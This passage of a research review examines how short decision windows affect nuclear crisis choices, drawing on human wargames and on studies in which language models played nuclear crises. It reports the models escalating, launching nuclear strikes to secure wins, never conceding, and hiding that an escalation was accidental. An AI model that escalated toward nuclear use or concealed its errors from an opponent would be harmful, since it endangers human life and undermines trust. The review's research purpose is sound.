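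Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. They described the cyber weapon and the vulnerability in nearly identical words, with the same warnings about uncertainty, but players trusted the weapon and tended to play down the vulnerability. Many teams with the vulnerability planned to repair it even though they had read that nobody knew how. Some teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway.

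Another possibility is that the teams hurried because they might lose their access. A short and uncertain decision window would then have led to aggression. The evidence is mixed. Some plans mention buying time or gaining an advantage, but only 45 percent of the teams with just a cyber weapon used it in the first scenario, and many others said they were saving it for later. A team that mainly feared losing its access would not have waited. The researchers could settle the question by telling some teams that their access would last a year.

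### Why the vulnerable teams held back

Strategists have long worried that a government might fire its nuclear weapons early if it expected to lose control of them. None of the teams with only a vulnerability did so. The second scenario probably had fewer than 30 such teams, so the true rate could be as high as about 10 percent, but the result rules out early launches being common. About 60 percent of players in this group said in the first scenario that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use, and 48 percent said so in the second.

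Some players held back because they suspected that their weapons would no longer work, and one had "doubts" that the country's nuclear deterrent was real. This kind of restraint is not reassuring, because a leader who holds back for that reason might decide differently after learning that the weapons still work.

Some of the restraint may also have come from players deciding as a group. Players chose their own roles, and the head of state had no special powers. One player who pushed for nuclear use reported being "overruled and impeached". Nobody could overrule an American president on nuclear use, so a single aggressive person could have more influence in a real crisis than in these games.

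The vulnerable teams also faced an easier choice than a president would during a missile attack. Other State had threatened to use nuclear weapons but had not fired any, so these teams were deciding whether to strike first. The cyberattack might never come, and its effects might wear off, whereas a president who believes that warheads will land in 15 minutes expects to lose the silo missiles for good. The games suggest that a possible loss of control does not by itself lead many groups to strike first, but they did not test how groups respond when the loss is certain and minutes away.

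### Giving up the decision early

Another way many teams planned to deal with the vulnerability was to let lower-level commanders or machines launch nuclear weapons without an order from the top. One team wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another planned to disconnect its command system and let the forces operate autonomously. A third would have announced that every nuclear site, submarines included, could retaliate if the enemy used nuclear weapons or if "we lose the war".

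These teams did not have to decide within minutes. Like the players in RAND's game on autonomous forces, they gave up the decision before it became urgent, but they did so because they feared they might have no chance to decide later. Pre-delegation, like a dead hand, reduces what the enemy gains by cutting off the leaders, so several teams wanted to tell Other State about their arrangements.

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a real arrangement of this kind, in which British nuclear submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the country's leadership. Some teams set a much lower bar for retaliation. In the first scenario, one team gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its command system, even if no nuclear weapon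 had exploded.

A commander who loses contact with the capital may not know whether the cause is a cyberattack or a broken machine. In June 1980, a single faulty chip made American warning screens show incoming missiles that did not exist. In a hypothetical case, a government delegates launch authority to 20 commanders, each with a 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding during a crisis that the conditions for a launch have been met. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 18 percent. Requiring two commanders to agree would reduce that risk but would also make retaliation slower and easier to disrupt.

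The teams' plans are most dangerous in combination. In the second scenario, more than four in five teams with a cyber weapon used it against the rival's nuclear command, and many considered this one of their milder options. If the rival had ordered its commanders to answer such an attack with nuclear weapons, a team could have started a nuclear war with a move it had chosen partly to avoid one. The teams did not play against each other, so none of them discovered this. A two-sided version of the game could show whether players would notice the danger in time or whether a warning from the other side would stop them.

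It is much harder to say how often leaders would delegate. Schneider and colleagues report that "many" teams turned to pre-delegation or automation and quote from their plans, but they give no percentage for each group, so it is hard to tell how much more often vulnerable teams delegated than teams that felt secure. The link is still plausible, because several teams named the vulnerability as their reason in their written explanations. Delegating also had no downside for the players, since no commander in the game misread a signal and no general objected to losing control of the weapons.

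The researchers gave every team about three hours, so they could not measure how a deadline would affect these choices. They could run the vulnerability version again, giving some teams 15 minutes and others an hour. If the hurried teams delegated more often, that would suggest that time pressure affects the decision to delegate as well as the decision to launch.

### Trust in people and machines

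Leaders who keep the decision for themselves still depend on others for information. Wehsener and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, to explore how officials would use AI in nuclear command. The State Department paid for the project, which brought together senior officials from the department, the Pentagon and the White House science office with researchers from AI companies.

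The players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. They first considered whether to add AI to their nuclear command system and how to respond if a rival did. In later rounds, the system combined several streams of data, advised on decisions, came under attack and helped with targeting. At each stage, the players discussed what they would do and what they would need to know before trusting it.

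Participants expressed more confidence in human advice than in machine advice. Some said that decision-makers learn how much to doubt a human source but not how much to doubt an algorithm. Others replied that people may overestimate how accurate human intelligence is. Preferring human advice is a mistake only if the machine is at least as reliable. The exercise could not settle the disagreement because it did not compare advice from the two sources with a known answer.

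The officials and the AI researchers also distrusted the systems for different reasons. The researchers asked whether such software could exist and how well its makers had tested it. The officials were uneasy about anything they found hard to understand, however realistic it was. The word "explainability" caused confusion because the researchers meant technical methods for examining how a model reaches its output, while the officials often meant that an expert could explain the result to them.

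This distrust can coexist with the automation bias that Skitka and colleagues measured. The students in their experiment were carrying out a task with a computer that was usually helpful, while the officials were discussing unfamiliar systems in the abstract. People may say they distrust machines and still defer to them when busy. Familiarity could matter too, as Horowitz and Kahn found.

Some of the players' decisions suggest how distrust could turn into reliance. Players were wary of many of the systems but willing to leave them running during the crisis to see how accurate they were. Some were comfortable testing the software this way but not using it. Testing and use may be hard to keep separate, because an adviser who sees a warning on a screen can't easily forget it, and a system that has been right all week may start to influence decisions before anyone has formally approved its use.

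One technical expert proposed distinguishing software that suggests a possibility from software that confirms one. Officers who treat an AI's warning of an attack as an idea to investigate will look for other evidence, but if they treat it as confirmation, they may stop looking. Investigating is safer but takes longer, so a short decision window could push officers to treat the warning as confirmation even if they had agreed in advance to investigate. Participants in the project concluded that AI in nuclear command should give leaders more time to check for false alarms and deception, though the exercise did not test whether any system could do this.

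Wehsener and colleagues did not compare time limits. They give no figures for how much more the players trusted people than AI, and they recommend further study of the size of that gap. A controlled version could give every player the same report, tell half that it came from an analyst and half that it came from an AI, and vary the report's accuracy and the time available to check it.

### Four imagined worlds

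The same institute held a larger workshop in Washington on April 10, 2025, with more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) contains the scenarios the participants used. Each scenario described a possible world around 2030, with either more or less AI in nuclear command and either stronger or weaker international rules.

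In the "AI Arms Race" world, countries adopt AI without shared rules, which shortens the time for decisions and raises the risk of a first strike. In a second, countries use AI widely but under strict human control, although some strategists doubt that this control would survive the time pressure of a crisis. In a third, countries keep AI out of the most important nuclear functions, and in a fourth, some countries show restraint while others do not. Participants discussed what might lead to each world, what could go wrong in it and which safeguards would help.

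The organizers asked participants not to "fight the scenario", so participants had to accept its premise that AI shortens decision time. Their discussions are therefore no evidence that it would. Nobody measured decisions under different deadlines, so the discussions also don't show that leaders would decide worse with less time.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025), the organizers called for real-world experimentation and for wargames that would test decision-support tools "under duress". They also concluded that no existing framework could credibly certify military AI, let alone AI for nuclear command. Researchers designing games therefore have to decide how often the software should be wrong without reliable figures for real systems.

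### The same crisis three times

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop run by the European Leadership Network, a think tank in London. Groups went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The participants included former military advisers, behavioral scientists and technology developers.

In the first round, the groups relied on diplomacy, intelligence updates and discussion. In the second, they also had to deal with AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruptions. The third round kept these problems but added automatic warnings at points where bias might affect the decision. The warnings were meant to make people question their assumptions before the group settled on an answer, and did not recommend a choice.

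Participants reported that they trusted AI selectively. They took its output as support when it matched what their group already believed. One said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking". They were more likely to set the output aside when it contradicted the group. This may help explain why some studies find too much trust in machines and others too little. The same officer could accept a false warning about a country he already suspects and dismiss a correct one about a country he considers friendly.

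Selective trust would be especially harmful when time is short. A group that gets the answer it expected has little reason to use scarce minutes checking it, so it may act on a mistake it would have caught in an unexpected answer. The petty officer on the Vincennes made a similar error without AI when he reported the descent he expected to see. Participants also thought that software could affect the pace of a discussion by displaying a new estimate, because everyone would turn to look at it. Clear graphs might make an uncertain estimate seem more precise than it was.

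Participants described another danger in being too confident about how a crisis would unfold. If an AI predicted a low chance of war, leaders might take a risk they would otherwise have avoided, assuming they could reverse it later. But participants also worried that leaders might act "just in case" on a warning that was probably false, when failing to respond to a real attack seemed unforgivable.

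These ideas are plausible, but the workshop is weak evidence of how often such things happen. The organizers had asked participants to look for bias, and much of the record is discussion of how real leaders might behave. Pogrebna and Paul do not report how many groups escalated in each round, and they describe the simulation as a prototype.

The order of the rounds creates another problem. Every group faced the same crisis first without the new technologies, then with them, and finally with the warnings about bias. If a group made fewer serious errors in the third round than in the second, the warnings might have helped, or the group might have learned from playing the crisis twice before. Having half the groups play the second and third rounds in the opposite order would help separate these explanations.

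The simulated crisis included time pressure from the start, but the organizers did not vary it separately, so it is unclear whether the warnings would help in a real emergency. A warning that takes 30 seconds to read and two minutes to discuss is a minor delay in a week-long crisis, but three would use up the seven minutes Blair's schedule gives a president to choose.

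## Language models as crisis players

People who play the same crisis three times learn from it, as the groups in the European Leadership Network's workshop may have. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to reply to prompts, can start every game with no memory of the last one. Researchers can therefore cheaply run the same crisis hundreds of times and change only the deadline. Hardly anyone has made that comparison with human players since Hermann's simulations in the 1960s.

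How models behave in a crisis also matters because they may advise leaders who are short of time. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a US command that feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. A model can list options in seconds, but a president with seven minutes to choose would have little time to question them. People often accept a machine's advice too readily even without a deadline.

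### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Payne works at King's College London and is not the deterrence theorist of the same surname quoted earlier. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

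State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta had a larger army and 347 warheads. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. It then announced a move and chose its real one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models picked from 30 options, each with a score they could not see. Complete surrender scored −95, a full-scale conventional assault 80, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population 1,000. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

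In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike. This figure may overstate how often anyone used a nuclear weapon, because the scale ranks a threat to destroy cities (850) above a tactical strike (450), so a side that only made the threat could be counted. All-out nuclear war broke out in three games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, however badly it was losing. The mildest move any model made, returning to the positions held before the crisis, accounted for about 7 percent of choices.

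Payne also built accidents into the games. A move at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming a move one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made it knew the change was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, and opponents interpreted accidents as aggression.

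### The model that changed

Nine of the games had no deadline in the story, although the models knew that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 had a known last turn, between turn 12 and turn 20, when the side holding more territory would win.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average score of its moves without a deadline | Average score with a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
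| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

(The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.)

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was passive. It kept predicting that other models would show more restraint than they did, and it lost to them every time. When it played itself, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. With a deadline, it reached the level of a nuclear strike in all eight games, compared with one of its four games against other models without a deadline. If the type of game had made no difference, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

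In one deadline game, a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the fifteenth and last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini cited that restraint when it predicted a conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

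Claude and Gemini played about as aggressively with a known last turn as without one, while the deadline raised GPT-5.2's aggression to their level. Claude's wins fell from six in six games to two in six, probably more because GPT-5.2 had become a tougher opponent than because Claude played differently. The measured effect of a deadline therefore depends on which model is tested, ranging from huge for GPT-5.2 to almost none for Claude.

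### What else changed with the deadline

Payne used different stories for the open-ended games and the deadline games. The open-ended games were about a country's reputation with its allies or a rivalry between a rising and a declining power. Two of the four deadline stories were about national survival. In one, the players read in their briefing that a nuclear attack was imminent and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In the other, losing meant the end of the country's independence. These instructions might have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive even with no deadline.

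Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but he thinks the deadline is the better explanation because each model behaved consistently across stories. The contest over minerals gives him some support, since GPT-5.2 went nuclear in both of its games there even though nothing threatened the country's survival. He also mentions earlier rounds of the story about an imminent attack, played without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back even though the briefing said survival depended on striking first. Those rounds would make the best comparison, but he gives no figures for them.

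Alarming wording alone seems to have little effect on models' answers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put single questions about nuclear policy to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In some versions of the crisis questions, they added that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of GPT-5.2's answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons by only about 4 percentage points. The result makes the deadline a more plausible cause of GPT-5.2's change, although a model answering a single question isn't competing against an opponent or at risk of losing a lead.

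The last turn cannot explain everything either. Half of the deadline games ended more than two turns early because one side had already won. A model in those games could have planned for the deadline, but it never reached the last turn.

### A deadline without a rush

The turn limit changed how much GPT-5.2 could gain by waiting, but it did not reduce the time the model had for any step of its decision. GPT-5.2 went through the same assessment, prediction and choice on the final turn as on the first, and reaching the last turn does not make a model tired or hurried.

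Suppose the losing side has a probability v of recovering later without nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike now would win with probability q but bring losses c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth. Striking is better if q − c is greater than v. With invented numbers of 0.7 for q and 0.3 for c, a strike is worth 0.4. If many turns remain and v is 0.5, the player should wait. On the last turn v is zero, so the same player should strike, even though its values and reasoning haven't changed.

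Payne's deadline involves only one of the pressures that a short decision window creates, the penalty for waiting. His result is therefore about strategy rather than stress, and it cannot show that leaders think badly when they have only minutes to decide. It does suggest that a player who has plenty of time to think can still escalate because an opportunity is about to disappear. If presidents respond the same way, training them to stay calm would not help much, but having forces that can survive an attack would.

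The game also makes a last-minute strike look better than it would be in a real crisis, because the war ended with the final turn and nobody could retaliate afterward. A president who launched before the silos were hit would still have to face the consequences.

The closest thing a language model has to thinking time is the text it writes before answering, so researchers would need to limit that text to study the effects of hurry. The little evidence there is suggests that more reasoning can make a model more aggressive rather than more restrained. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told models to win a game against a country that could not hit back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 40 percent of runs when it was already far ahead. After Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, it launched in 93 percent. The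 instruction may have had effects besides lengthening the reasoning, such as suggesting that the task called for cold calculation.

### Experts and older models in the same crisis

None of these games had human players, so they cannot show whether people would have done the same. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same crisis to people and language models. The people were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games, simulating a team of six in each. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the older models' results are now mostly of historical interest, but the experts' results are still useful.

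The players advised the US president during a standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. They first set the rules for opening fire, including whether a new AI defense system could pick targets or shoot without human approval. In the second part, they planned what to do after the system had fired on the militia boats and caused heavy casualties.

Lamparth and colleagues varied three things at random:

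- the AI system correctly assessed threats either 70 to 85 percent or 95 to 99 percent of the time
- its crew had either basic or thorough training
- after the shooting, China either moved to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan or called for calm

Only China's behavior had a statistically significant effect on what the experts chose. The accuracy of an automatic weapon made no clear difference to the rules they set for it, but with about 24 teams in each group, the comparison could have missed a difference of almost 30 percentage points on any one choice.

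GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern as the experts, but GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models matched the experts less well. All three models were more cautious than the experts about shooting and were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. In the second part, however, they were also more likely to take the warlike step of increasing weapons production at home.

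The experts and the simulated advisers differed most in how they argued. The experts debated one another, while the simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". Describing all the members of a simulated team as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the team's decisions. This may be partly because a single model wrote the dialogue for all six members. A planner could not have used these models to find out how a particular leader would behave.

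Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices, as in Touchent's experiment. This brought the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts', but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. All the players were planning for the week ahead, and nobody varied the deadline, so the game provides no evidence about decisions made in minutes.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now obsolete. In each run, one model controlled eight nations for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly later, even when the scenario began without a conflict. Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never ordered one, and in the peaceful scenario nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions. But they made up 7 percent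 of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

Rivera and colleagues saw a precedent in the computer-assisted games of the 1950s, although people made all the moves in RAND's version.

### Why the models escalated

Payne looks for the cause in the models themselves. Given the same briefings, Claude repeatedly threatened to destroy cities but never did so, Gemini swung between restraint and extreme force, and GPT-5.2 held back until a deadline approached. He suggests that GPT-5.2 learned restraint because the people who rated its answers during training preferred peaceful ones. On this view, the training made violence less likely without ruling it out, and the prospect of certain defeat was enough to trigger it. He cannot test the idea without access to OpenAI's training records.

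The prospect of defeat may not have been necessary to prompt a nuclear strike. In one version of Touchent's game, the model's side held 55 percent of a disputed resource and its opponent 10 percent, so it would have won without a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 launched anyway in every English run. That game included no threat of retaliation, and the prompt described it as an academic exercise, so GPT-5.2 may have treated the strike as a risk-free way to make sure of winning.

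In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame models' failure to de-escalate on their training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to end a limited nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, which do not become training data. Rivera and colleagues had already suggested that writing on international relations might bias models toward escalation.

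Panda and Reddie also conclude that games between models are evidence about models, not about the people who would fight a nuclear war. They are right about the launch rates. The point about last turns still holds, because it depends on what a player stands to gain or lose by waiting, and that calculation applies to any player who wants to win. But only games with human players can show how strongly people respond to it.

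A third explanation is that models escalate because they are told to win. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. At first, the players set their own aims, and they carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

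League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. That is enough to show that models do not always use nuclear weapons in such a crisis, but not how often they do. Suppose they had run the last two versions three times each, and nuclear war had followed every time with the objective and never without it. If the objective made no difference, that result would still occur by chance one time in 20.

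League and Dawson's games differed from Payne's in more than the objective. Their players could write any move they liked, while his chose from a menu, and a menu that includes nuclear strikes may make a strike seem normal to consider. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered. Running one model more times would make the estimate for that model more precise, but it would not remove a bias peculiar to that model.

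Payne's scoring gives their suspicion some support, because his rules usually awarded territory to the side that escalated further. Lamparth and colleagues also found signs in 2024 that stating a goal can affect a model's choices. They tried their briefing with and without the president's priorities, which put the lives of American troops first and avoiding escalation last. GPT-3.5 was 17 percentage points more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included those priorities.

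But goals cannot fully explain the models' behavior, because models with the same goal behave very differently. Touchent told all nine of his models to win. When the two sides were evenly matched and the prompt was in English, GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons in every run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 93 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Opus launched in 90 percent of runs when its side was losing. The differences between models support Payne's view, and the increase in Opus's launch rate shows that the situation matters too.

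Touchent also found some of the best evidence for the role of training text. He kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese, and its launch rate when far ahead fell from 93 to 37 percent. The rules and the goal had not changed, so neither can explain the drop. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. In the main experiment, Claude's Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral consequences and lost lives, though the prompt mentioned neither. But GPT-5.2 and several other models launched in almost every run, whatever the language.

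*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, a 2026 study of a simulated dispute over Greenland, points to a similar mixture of causes. It reports that all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, but by different amounts.

Jensen and colleagues report a much lower rate of nuclear use than Payne, partly because they count single answers and he counts whole games. Their models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers to crisis questions and to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. Payne's 95 percent is a share of games, which lasted about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of the games would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap could come from the pressure to win, the presence of an opponent or the choice of models.

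Jensen and colleagues also show why a few runs can mislead. They asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others.

Some models do end a crisis peacefully most of the time. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), a model played through the Cuban missile crisis 60 times, and 93 percent of the paths ended in de-escalation. However, history books describe how famous crises like this one ended, so a peaceful result may show only that a model trained on them is repeating what happened. League and Dawson saw the same problem in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

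League and Dawson propose an experiment that could separate some of these causes. Researchers would use one fixed version of a model and one scenario, and vary whether the game assigns a goal and whether players choose from a menu. A few hundred runs would be enough, but no published study seems to have done this yet. Researchers could add a known last turn as a third factor, making eight combinations. With 50 runs of each, they could compare 200 games with a deadline to 200 otherwise identical games without one, and a difference of more than about ten percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. They could then limit how much the model may write before each move to see whether hurry has a separate effect.

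## What wargames can and cannot establish

Fifty runs of each version is a small number for a language model but a very large one for human players. The main games described so far rarely varied the time to decide, and most of those with human players were played only a few times.

| Game | Varied the time to decide? | Who played | Independent plays | What researchers looked at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
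| Hermann's simulations, 1960s | Yes, short or long | Navy petty officers | 11 runs in one analysis | Options considered, messages, emotions |
| Averch and Lavin, 1964 | Only along with other changes | RAND researchers | 3 games about different crises | Threats, escalation, planning |
| Ivory Item drill, 1977 | No | President Carter and officials | 1 | How the conference call worked |
| Ivy League, 1982 | No | Former senior officials | 1 | Plans and procedures |
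| Proud Prophet, 1983 | No | Several hundred officials and officers | 1 | How war plans held up |
| RAND's game on autonomous forces, 2020 | No | Teams for rival countries | 1 | Escalation and signaling |
| Nuclear Biscuit, 2021 | No known comparison | Students and policy professionals | 79 people, in press reports | Whether people launched |
| CSIS, 2023 | No | 29 national security professionals | 2 groups | Severity of responses |
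| Schneider and colleagues, 2023 | No | 580 people, from students to a former head of state | 115 teams | Nuclear use, alerts, cyberattacks |
| Lamparth and colleagues, 2024 | No | 214 experts; 3 language models | 48 teams; 80 games per model | Actions chosen |
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | No | 5 language models | Repeated runs from 3 starting points | Escalation over 14 simulated days |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, 2025 | No | 50 officials and analysts | 4 sessions | Recommendations and open questions |
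| Payne, 2026 | The number of turns, not the time to think | 3 language models | 21 games | Severity of moves, wins |
| League and Dawson, 2026 | No | AI players | 3 versions, a few runs each | Nuclear use |

The fourth column counts games or teams where possible, because teammates influence one another and each turn depends on the one before. Payne's games averaged 21.6 turns without a deadline and 11.1 with one, so counting each turn as separate evidence would give a game without a deadline almost twice the weight of a game with one.

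### Few plays and no comparison group

Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues write in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (2022) that organizers almost never repeat a discussion-based wargame with exactly the same scenario and starting conditions. If such a game ends in nuclear war, nobody can tell whether the short deadline or one forceful player was responsible. Games that their designers call analytic often have the same weakness. League and Dawson write that most of those they reviewed had too few baseline games for comparison and did not adequately work out how much of the results could be due to chance.

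Many wargamers reply that they never meant a single game to settle anything. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials across the Pentagon for *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of the department's wargames. The officials said that wargames do not predict events and that nobody should use just one to justify a major decision. They recommended running games in series, together with exercises and computer models. Becca Wasser, who headed the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave Gordon similar advice in *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, and added that two participants can take different lessons from the same game.

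A single game can reveal a problem, as when one drill showed that more than 20 people were on the line with Carter. But the claim about short decision windows is that they make leaders go wrong more often, and one game cannot measure how much more often.

PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution, defends games differently, arguing that they are most useful for explaining why players made their choices. Players' explanations are worth collecting, but they may not know what influenced their choices. A player who launched after seven minutes, for example, can't tell whether he would have launched if he'd had an hour to decide.

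The number of plays needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 30 percent of teams escalate when they have an hour and 50 percent when they have a few minutes. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and they accept a 5 percent risk of seeing one that isn't there. The number of plays in each group is then

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 93

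Here 0.4 is the average of the two escalation rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance. Two groups need 186 plays, or 930 people in teams of five. If the short window raised escalation only from 30 to 40 percent, each group would need 356 plays, and the study would need 3,560 people.

Schneider and colleagues ran one of the largest human games in the table, with 115 teams. If they had split those teams into just two groups, with short and long decision windows, they would have had about a 59 percent chance of detecting the rise from 30 to 50 percent. A study of that size could easily miss an effect that would matter a great deal in a real crisis.

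The number of games is small partly because of cost. According to GAO, the Pentagon's special fund for wargames has received $10 million a year, and most of its awards are between $200,000 and $500,000. At $200,000 each, 186 separately funded games would cost about $37 million. But repeating an existing game costs much less than designing a new one, especially if people can play online.

Two projects show that wargames can involve large numbers of players. Letchford and colleagues built SIGNAL, a board and online game about three fictional countries, to test whether new kinds of nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Thousands of people have played it in hundreds of games. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a later game, Tantalus, with 1,090 players in 394 games. Such games are less realistic. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that SIGNAL is less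 immersive than a traditional wargame and lacks a seminar's contact with policymakers.

### Players who are not leaders

Senior civilian leaders seldom take part in the Pentagon's wargames, and a colonel or someone more junior often plays their roles, according to Anderson. Most academic games use students or members of the public, who are even less like the people who would make the decision.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of participants matters a lot. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, gave the same counterterrorism problem to American military officers and to students. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, while over 90 percent of the officers wanted to act, so an estimate of how often officers act based on the students would have been far too low. The officers were also more inclined to settle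 for an option that seemed good enough than to look for the best one.

An experiment on deadlines depends less on who the players are, because it compares similar people under different conditions. In an invented example, students launch in 20 percent of games when they have an hour and 35 percent when they have seven minutes, while officers launch in 50 and 65 percent. The shorter deadline raises the launch rate by 15 percentage points in both groups, so the students' games give the right estimate of its effect on officers, even though they greatly understate how often officers launch.

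Effects seem to carry over more often than overall rates. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens. Only 19 of 162 effects differed significantly between the two groups, according to Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. This may also explain why Mandel found little difference between students and professionals. He looked mainly at how decision-making changed during a game, which is closer to an effect than to an overall rate.

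The comparison is encouraging, but a real difference may not reach statistical significance, particularly in a small sample. Officers and students could also differ more under a deadline, because officers who already settle for the first acceptable option may lose less than students who like to compare everything.

Wargames also need people to play the adversary, and officials told GAO that they struggled to find qualified experts. Averch and Lavin's Soviet teams rarely argued about doctrine, and the two thought this was partly because Americans could not reproduce the values of Soviet leaders. A game about launch under attack avoids most of this problem, since the missiles are already on their way and the adversary has little left to decide.

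### Nothing real to lose

Averch and Lavin admitted that no game can reproduce the emotions of a real crisis. They also thought that imagination could not make up for the lack of real surprise. Their players' decisions took effect without the resistance and delay that even a president's orders sometimes meet.

Wargamers reply that players become more absorbed than outsiders expect. Schneider and colleagues quote Thomas Schelling's recollection that participants came to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real". Rautenbach (2025) argues in *Play to prevent* that players behave more like their real counterparts than survey respondents do, because choices in a game have consequences. This is plausible but hard to verify for nuclear war. A player may take the problem seriously without feeling anything like the fear of someone whose family is about to die.

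Booth and Reddie make the more practical argument that wargames are sometimes the only source of data. They are right about deterrence, because a country that was never going to attack looks exactly like one that a threat has stopped. The argument is weaker for decisions made in minutes, because investigators have studied false alarms and mistaken shootings in which officers believed that the danger was real. Researchers can compare what players do with what those officers did.

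### Rules, umpires and the urge to act

Averch and Lavin were unusually frank about how much the organizers can influence a game. Their control team ran the crisis and played every country except the two superpowers and, in the first game, Norway. When the Soviet team in the third game heard that an important smaller country was wavering, it offered to accept the American terms. The control team then changed that country's behavior to keep the game going. The game is therefore not good evidence that such crises are hard to end.

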